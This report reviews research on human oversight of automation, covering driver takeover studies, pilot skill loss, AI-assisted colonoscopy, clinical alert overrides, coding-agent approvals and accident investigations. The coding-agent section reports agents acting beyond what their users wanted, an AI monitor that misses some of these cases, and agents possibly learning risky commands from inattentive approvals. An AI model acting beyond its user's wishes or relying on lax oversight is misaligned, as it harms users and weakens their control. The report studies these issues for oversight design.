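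Reliability information may also change beliefs without changing behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system made people's estimates of its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 experiment with an aid for identifying soldiers as friend or enemy, people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. The results may differ partly because of how people could use the information, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to test this.

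Even people who use a confidence figure may use it inefficiently. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which an aid gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. In related experiments published in 2017, Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley had people classify images of coloured dots with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time, then compared their performance with several mathematical models of how to combine two opinions. The participants' performance was closest to that of the least efficient models, and they did about equally well whether or not the aid indicated how certain it was.

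An inaccurate confidence figure does more harm than no figure if people believe it. In a 2024 study, Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people had difficulty noticing when an AI's confidence figures were too high or too low. They relied too much on overconfident AI and too little on underconfident AI. Telling people that the figures were inaccurate helped them notice the errors, but they then trusted the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve. Correcting the figures before showing them is therefore safer than asking operators to allow for the error.

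Such figures can also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, and that the effect could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether answers were right reduced the effect. An operator's self-confidence is then a less independent guide to whether to trust the machine or themselves, because the machine's confidence has influenced it.

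An AI may also be unsure for different reasons. It might be unable to tell a leak from a shadow in a blurred image, or it might have a clear image of a type of pipe that it has not seen before. Tomsett and colleagues recommend estimating these kinds of uncertainty separately. A second photograph may help with the blurred image, but the image of the new pipe should go to an engineer who knows that type. A single confidence figure, such as 60 per cent, would not show which kind of uncertainty is present. An AI can also report high confidence on images unlike any it has seen.

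### Displays of goals, reasoning and predictions

People supervising an autonomous system need to know what it will do next as well as whether its last answer was right. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of information that a display can give. The first covers the system's goals and current actions, the second adds the reasons for those actions, and the third adds predicted outcomes and how uncertain those predictions are. Researchers call designs that provide such information "transparent".

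In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Participants directed unmanned air, land and sea vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended a first and a second plan, and its first choice was wrong three times out of eight. When the display gave participants more of this information, they made better choices without taking longer or having a greater workload. They also trusted the program more, which was a benefit because they rejected more of its bad plans too.

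More information can also make people do worse. Julia Wright and colleagues (2016) had participants guide a convoy while a route-planning program suggested changes, about two-thirds of which were right. Participants who saw the program's reasons made better decisions and accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none. A third group, which also saw further detail about the program's reasoning, made worse decisions and accepted more wrong suggestions than the group that saw the shorter version. Participants also had to watch for threats and answer messages, so they had little time to work out what the extra detail meant.

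Experienced operators do not benefit from every form of transparency. In three experiments published in 2021, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Operators performed better when shown what automatic controllers and safety devices were doing to individual pumps and valves. Separate displays about automation that carried out whole procedures did not produce the same benefit. One possible reason is that the first kind of information appeared next to the equipment it described, whereas the second required operators to look elsewhere and connect what they read to the equipment.

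In a 2022 review of 17 experiments, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir found that transparency generally improved situation awareness and performance without increasing workload. The result was clearest when operators responded to a system's proposals or supervised its actions. But the experiments covered different tasks and displays, and researchers often measured workload by asking participants how hard they had worked. Those ratings can miss added workload that appears only when several things go wrong at once, so a company should test its display in a busy emergency as well as on a normal shift.

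For the pipeline drones, the map could show each drone's next three stretches of pipe, its reason for any change of route and its expected battery level on landing. An operator would then see that a drone was about to turn towards a power line or run low on battery. A running commentary from eight drones would be far too much to read, so the display should give further reasons only when the operator selects a drone or a drone's plan changes.

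## Studies of people using real systems

Researchers have checked whether the laboratory effects appear in real work by observing drivers, pilots and doctors using real equipment or realistic simulators, and by studying software usage logs.

### A car that drives well for half an hour

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers on a track in Sweden. All worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers told the drivers to supervise the car and said they could steer or brake at any time. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable model of a parked car. The driver then had about three seconds to avoid the obstacle.

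The first 30 drivers received only brief instructions, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One looked away for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told these drivers about the car's limits, either in a two-page manual or in a half-hour class that explained that the car did not detect objects on the road. If the drivers looked away too long or too often, they got a message to pay attention. Half of those who took the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

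The reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Shortly before the obstacle, drivers who got them were looking ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the first group. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle.

| Preparation and reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, attention reminders | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Class, attention reminders | Bag | 15 | 4 |
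| Class, attention reminders | Model car | 15 | 3 |
| Class, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Class, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Model car | 15 | 5 |

Among drivers who took the class, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel hit the obstacle, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. These groups are too small to show that holding the wheel makes no difference. Requiring drivers to hold it could plausibly have cut the crash rate by as much as 15 percentage points or raised it by almost 30.

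Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers to see when each one reacted. All but one were looking at the road throughout the last two seconds. Drivers who had to hold the wheel did not start steering noticeably sooner than those who didn't have to. Only about half the drivers who crashed steered at all, and none of them braked.

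The drivers' responses differed more clearly according to how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, which they rated afterwards. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, or had realised too late that it would not. Half an hour of good driving by the car had apparently influenced them more than the class had.

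Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who had just hit a rubbish bag might have reported high trust to explain why they did nothing. The study also had no group that drove manually, so the results don't show how many attentive drivers would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car.

One group also had a warning that the car could fail. About 15 minutes into the drive, the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six of these 16 drivers did nothing, and five of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later. Seeing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or the drivers may have regained their trust in the meantime.

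The 28 per cent figure does not predict crashes on real roads, because the track had no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, and researchers sat in the back. Two of the drivers who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene. A driver can watch an obstacle approach and still wait for the car to deal with it, which matters for design because a camera that tracks the driver's eyes cannot detect this.

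### How quickly drivers take over

The Volvo drivers had to notice the problem themselves. Some cars let the driver do other things until the system reaches its limits, then prompt the driver to take over. In later tests, Pipkorn found that fewer drivers crashed at the same kind of obstacle when the car prompted them to take over beforehand.

A car that needs its driver to take over must ask early enough for the driver to respond. Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the event that calls for action, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the overall mean as 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels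 about 90 metres in that time.

The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks were so different. People took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign in one study, and almost 20 seconds to take over in another, where the car counted down from 60. An earlier review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers who have more time tend to take longer. The last column below shows what Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer, which is the warning time minus the average takeover time.

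| Warning time | Average takeover time | Average buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers need more than the second or so that the first row might suggest, because people who have to hurry often take over badly, for example by steering too hard. More time makes takeovers safer up to a point, but if the request comes very early, drivers may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm.

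Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang noted in a 2020 presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. That distribution has a long tail of slow responses. Suppose that drivers take three seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 260 would need more than seven seconds. If they followed a log-normal distribution, a common type of skewed distribution, about one in 47 would. A company that tested 20 drivers would probably not see any this slow.

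The 2019 meta-analysis found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Holding a phone or doing a visual task slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect. Almost all of these studies used driving simulators, so the results are better evidence of which designs are faster than of how many seconds a driver needs on a real road.

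Takeover times in real cars tend to be shorter. Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which the manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of the drivers were test drivers, whose job was to expect failures, so an ordinary driver reading email may well be slower.

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening, so a fast response is not necessarily a good one. In a 2024 study, Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers took at least 15 seconds after a takeover to return to their normal pattern of looking at the road. A pipeline drone that hands over control in gusty wind should therefore hover or climb to a safe height first, so the operator has time to look around before steering.

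### Getting used to attention reminders

To learn what people do once a system becomes familiar, researchers have lent them cars fitted with cameras and recorded their everyday driving. A simulator or a half-hour drive cannot show this. The cars had partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

In a 2021 study, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, followed volunteers for four weeks. Drivers whose car could steer itself became more likely over the month to use a phone or take both hands off the wheel. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, cites another study that found the same trend in recordings and in drivers' own reports. Those drivers also said they had become more focused on the road, which is a reason to doubt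 self-reports of attention.

In 2024, the institute published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. Autopilot measured attention partly by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. About half the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough.

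The drivers usually responded within about three seconds, so the reminders seldom escalated. But over the weeks, they looked away and did other things more often in the seconds around a reminder, and they let go of the wheel again sooner after it stopped. They had learned how much the system required them to do. The study included only 14 drivers and one model of car, so it cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a company could see prompt responses to every reminder while its drivers were paying less attention.

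Nordhoff describes earlier research in which some Tesla users manipulated the steering wheel so that the car would register them as attentive. Cars may switch off the automation when they detect too little attention, which gives drivers a reason to comply but also to look for ways around the check.

A camera is harder to fool than a steering sensor, but the Volvo drivers who crashed would have passed a gaze check. A better check would test whether the operator understands the situation. Instead of having the drone operator click a button every ten minutes, the system could occasionally display a question about which drone is closest to its battery limit. The question should appear at a quiet moment, since answering it takes attention away from the drones.

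### What pilots forget

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose their manual skill and their working knowledge of the process. Airline pilots are a good group for testing this because many have used automation for decades.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner, Richard Geven, Matthias Recker and Jonathan Schooler, 2014) reports a study of sixteen airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, in both routine and unusual situations. The researchers graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

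The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They made more frequent and more serious mistakes in the thinking that automation normally does for them: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

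This suggests that pilots can keep some mental skills by following what the automation does, without doing the task themselves. But the researchers did not assign pilots to pay attention or to daydream, and pilots who were already weaker at navigation may have found it harder to follow the automation. The study included only 16 pilots, and because nobody had measured their skills before they began using automated aircraft, it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost.

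Manual skill can fade too. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings each month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible because a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still fly acceptably.

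Airlines can counter the loss of manual skill by having pilots fly by hand now and then. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions this as one of the lessons aviation has already learned. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that hand-flying alone would address only part of the problem. A pilot who steers by hand while following a computed route on a map practises the controls but not the navigation. Similarly, a drone operator should sometimes plan a route or judge a thermal image unaided, as well as fly by hand.

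### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors can lose skill within months of starting to use AI. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist usually removes them. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

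At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI software that marked possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

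| Period | AI used | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less able to find adenomas without it. If so, patients would be worse off whenever the software was unavailable.

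However, a before-and-after comparison cannot establish this because other things may have changed at the same time. The table lists 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the centres' doctors may have been busier and spent less time on each patient. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not account for.

The last row of the table is also hard to explain by lost skill alone. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had without it three months earlier. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else lowered detection in both kinds of examination. In the second period, the detection rate was only 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

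Comparison centres that did not introduce AI would help to separate these explanations. If detection at those centres had fallen from 28 to 24 per cent over the same six months, four of the six points would probably be due to something that affected all the centres, and only two could be due to AI. If it had stayed at 28 per cent, the evidence that AI caused the fall would be much stronger. Assigning centres at random to start using AI early or late would be better still, because centres that choose to adopt AI may differ from the others.

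Even a decline that AI did cause might reflect a habit of reliance rather than a loss of skill. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively on days when no marks appear. That habit might disappear after a week without the software, while a lost skill would take longer to recover. Researchers could tell the two apart by withdrawing the AI for several weeks and tracking the detection rate.

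The study still gives hospitals good reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI when they introduce it, since keeping records is a small burden compared with the harm of missing cancers. Hospitals should start well before the AI arrives, because three months of earlier data is not enough to tell whether the detection rate was already falling.

### Alerts that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

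Many of these alerts may not have been worth following, so the figures may not be evidence of the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined this in a 2014 study of outpatient care. Over three years, about two million prescriptions produced 157,483 alerts, and clinicians overrode 52.6 per cent of them. Reviewers then judged whether a sample of these overrides were appropriate.

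Clinicians overrode 77 per cent of alerts about allergies and 78 per cent of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. About half of all overrides were justified, but the share was 92 per cent for allergy alerts and 12 per cent for kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have treated these as the same problem, when it needed to remove unnecessary allergy alerts and find out why clinicians were ignoring useful kidney alerts.

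Many hospitals blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that can describe different things. Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). Clinicians might have too much work or too many alerts to sort through, or they might become desensitised, responding less to an alert the more often they have seen it. The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013, covering drug alerts and reminders about care such as tests that were due.

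With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. If this drop is proportional, a reminder that clinicians accept 30 per cent of the time when it appears alone would be accepted about 10 per cent of the time when it appears with three others. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference to acceptance.

About a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians also became 10 per cent less likely to accept reminders when the share of repeats rose by five percentage points. But their responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as they would have if clinicians were becoming desensitised.

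The records do not show what caused these patterns. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, and a doctor treating an urgent problem may be right to postpone a routine test. Ignoring a repeated alert can also be sensible, since the doctor may have already considered it and decided not to act. Either way, removing repeated alerts would save effort and lose little information.

The pipeline software probably also repeats flags. It might flag the same patch of ground every day because a stream underneath keeps it cold. The operator should be able to mark the patch as known, so that the software flags it again only if it grows or gets colder. The company should also check how many flags arrive together, because 40 flags may get more careful attention if they are spread over a shift than if they arrive at once.

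### Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent may ask the programmer for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, to prevent harmful actions such as deleting files the programmer wants to keep. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of these requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that users have to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. They also cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, as some participants in the 2026 coding-agent experiment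 did.

An approval rate of 93 per cent is consistent with fatigue, but it does not show that users are approving requests they should refuse. Suppose two programmers each receive the same 1,000 requests and should refuse 40 of them.

| | First programmer | Second programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 930 | 930 |
| Harmful requests refused | 38 | 2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 32 | 68 |
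| Harmful requests approved | 2 | 38 |

The two programmers have the same approval rate, although the first is an excellent supervisor and the second is almost useless. A 93 per cent approval rate alone would prove that users wrongly approve some requests only if more than 7 per cent of requests deserved refusal. If only ten requests in 1,000 did, a perfect supervisor would approve 99 per cent, and someone who approved 93 per cent would be refusing at least 60 harmless requests.

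Anthropic also published data on how users change with experience, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Claude Code has a setting that lets the agent act without asking for permission each time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops and hands back to the user.)

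Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. It could be a good use of attention if experienced users know when to look, but not if they notice only the obvious mistakes or notice mistakes too late to undo them.

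The figures fit other explanations too. People who had a bad experience with the agent may have stopped using it, so those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, with more occasions to interrupt. And someone who no longer approves individual actions has to interrupt to stop one, whereas a new user can refuse permission. To separate these explanations, a company would need to follow the same people over time on similar tasks.

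These records also don't show whether the interruptions were right. A programmer who stops an agent just before it deletes a database counts the same as one who stops it because they misread its plan. Anthropic sells the product and chose which figures to publish, though outsiders have no comparable records.

Anthropic responded to the high approval rate by letting a second AI program decide on many actions in place of the user. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, this program failed to stop 17 per cent. That figure is more informative than the approval rate because people had already established that the agent should not have acted. To judge whether the program does better than users, a company would need to know how many of the same actions its users would have approved.

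Poor approvals could also affect future agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on feedback from users who are no longer paying attention. If a tired user approves a risky command and the developer treats the approval as a sign of good work, the agent may learn to propose similar commands. They infer this risk from how developers train such systems and do not measure how often it occurs.

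Some companies have added a second reviewer. The Straits Times reports that Amazon has told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. The senior engineer may see a problem that the first reviewer missed. But if agents help junior engineers produce twice as much code, the senior engineer has twice as much to approve and may check less of each change.

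### Finding out whether the operator was right

Field data show how people behave once a machine has become routine. The Tesla drivers needed weeks to learn how little they had to do to respond to the reminders. Clinicians' responses to repeated alerts also depend on real patients they have seen before. Researchers would have to simulate a year of the clinicians' work to find the same pattern.

These records usually don't include the correct answer. In the Volvo experiment, the researchers had placed the obstacle themselves, so they knew what every driver should have done. Nobody knows how many adenomas the Polish endoscopists missed, because when a doctor finds nothing, the patient may have no adenoma or one that the doctor overlooked. An immediate second examination would reveal some of the missed adenomas, but few patients would want one. Hospitals can also wait to see which patients develop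 cancer, but that takes years.

Crews rarely report a lapse of vigilance that has no consequences, so incident reports cannot be used to measure how dangerous lapses are. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study of reports that US aviation staff had sent to NASA. Of the incidents in which people seemed to have relied too much on automation, 77 per cent probably involved a lapse of vigilance. But if pilots' vigilance lapses on most flights, the risk from each lapse may be tiny.

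Companies can find some of the missing answers by having experts review a random sample of cases, as Nanji and colleagues did with overridden alerts. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. If one in 100 approved requests were harmful, an expert who reviewed 200 approved requests would still have about a 13 per cent chance of finding no harmful ones. Planted test cases need fewer reviews, because the company already knows the answers. A software company could use both methods. It could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests to measure how many its programmers catch, and review real approvals to find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

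## Accident investigations

Unlike most records of everyday use, an accident report starts from a known failure. Recorders often show what the machine and the operator did, but investigators find it harder to establish what the operator believed.

### A test car with a distracted operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

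| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
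| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

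Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no sign of this.

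The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Drivers in experiments need about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so some attentive operators might have braked too late to stop completely.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

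About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The operator had driven this route 73 times in automated mode. Even if every trip had gone perfectly, she could only have concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that serious errors would occur on fewer than about one trip in 25. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and its training warned operators about jaywalkers, so the company had far more information than she did.

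Uber later put a second operator back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. It could have done all this before the crash, so management was a larger cause than the NTSB's wording suggests.

### Hands-free driving into stopped cars

In two fatal crashes in 2024, customers were driving Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on. This commercially available system steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how one Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the other driver. The second hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing two people. Neither the Mach-E drivers nor their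 cars braked or steered before impact.

The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably also using her phone. The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation in both cases, along with weaknesses in Ford's design.

A camera in each car tracked the driver's gaze and gave an alert after five continuous seconds away from the road. A brief glance back restarted the count. If a half-second glance was enough, a driver could look away for 4.5 seconds at a time, or 90 per cent of the journey, and never get an alert. The camera also could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

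Ford's cruise control could also give drivers a wrong mental model. It slows behind moving traffic, but Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. This prevents sudden braking when the sensors mistake a sign or a bridge for a car. The manual warns that cruise control does not prevent crashes but does not mention this limitation. A driver who has often felt the car slow for traffic could reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped vehicle too. Ford told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking, a separate system, to respond reliably at such speeds at night.

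David Shepardson, a journalist, reported that Ford noted alcohol had impaired one of the drivers. This impairment is a good reason not to attribute the Philadelphia crash to automation alone, but it does not explain the San Antonio crash. In both places, the driver just ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier, so an attentive person could avoid them. There was little time to do so, however, and the driver who swerved in Philadelphia lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

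### A stall that the pilots did not recognise

The crew of Air France 447 were trying to control their aircraft but did not understand what was happening to it. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in July 2012.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to deal with the problem. Within 11 seconds, one said they had lost their speed readings, but neither began the procedure for this fault.

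The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose. The plane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The recordings ended less than three minutes later.

The BEA found several reasons why the pilots might have misunderstood the situation. Messages on the screen listed the loss of the autopilot and other consequences of the fault, but none stated that the computers had rejected the speed readings. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, and may have directed the pilot to raise the nose.

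The stall warning was misleading too. Airbus had designed it to stop when measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings below that speed as invalid. Deep in the stall, lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning, while raising the nose stopped it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the warning by raising the nose. Someone who did not know that the plane had stalled could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

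The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. They had no in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling, and it linked this to the design of the warning and the way airlines train pilots.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions another concern, that Airbus's automatic protections had eroded pilots' skills. Such erosion would fit Bainbridge's argument, but the accident is poor evidence of it, since pilots who have never practised flying by hand at high altitude may never have learned the skill.

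### A design that assumed a quick response

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to lower the nose automatically when a sensor showed it was dangerously high. MCAS used one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had not told airline pilots about MCAS before the Lion Air crash, so the crew had no mental model of it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise its effect as a familiar fault in the motor that trims the aircraft, and switch the motor off. But the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column, which Boeing had not included when it tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Kahn and colleagues quote the NTSB's finding that the pilots' responses "did not match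 the assumptions" behind Boeing's safety assessment.

That finding covered three flights. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from instructions that Boeing issued after the first crash, and they also switched off the motor, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to adjust the trim by hand.

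The Ethiopian flight crashed even though its crew had a correct mental model. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too high. Both changes reduce the need for pilots to respond quickly and correctly, which suggests that the design was the larger cause.

### Similar weapons, different crews

An operator's mistakes are hard to separate from the effects of training when everyone has had the same training. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with similar automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Each can identify targets and fire automatically, or its crew can make those decisions.

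In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had to approve the engagement and did, which is a commission error. Breaking Defense quotes Major General Michael Vane describing the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". A British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

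False alarms were likely because enemy missiles were rare compared with aircraft flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites figures from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In the first 30 days of fighting, there were nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft flights. If the system had recognised all nine attacks and mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 50 alarms, 41 of them false. The real number would depend on how many flights came within range, but a crew that trusted every alarm would mostly be firing at friendly aircraft.

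Army guidance from 2002 told crews to use automatic engagement by default, and critics said training relied on rote drills. The Defense Science Board blamed the system's operating philosophy, displays and software as well as human failures. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each target and taught them that the equipment for telling friend from foe could fail.

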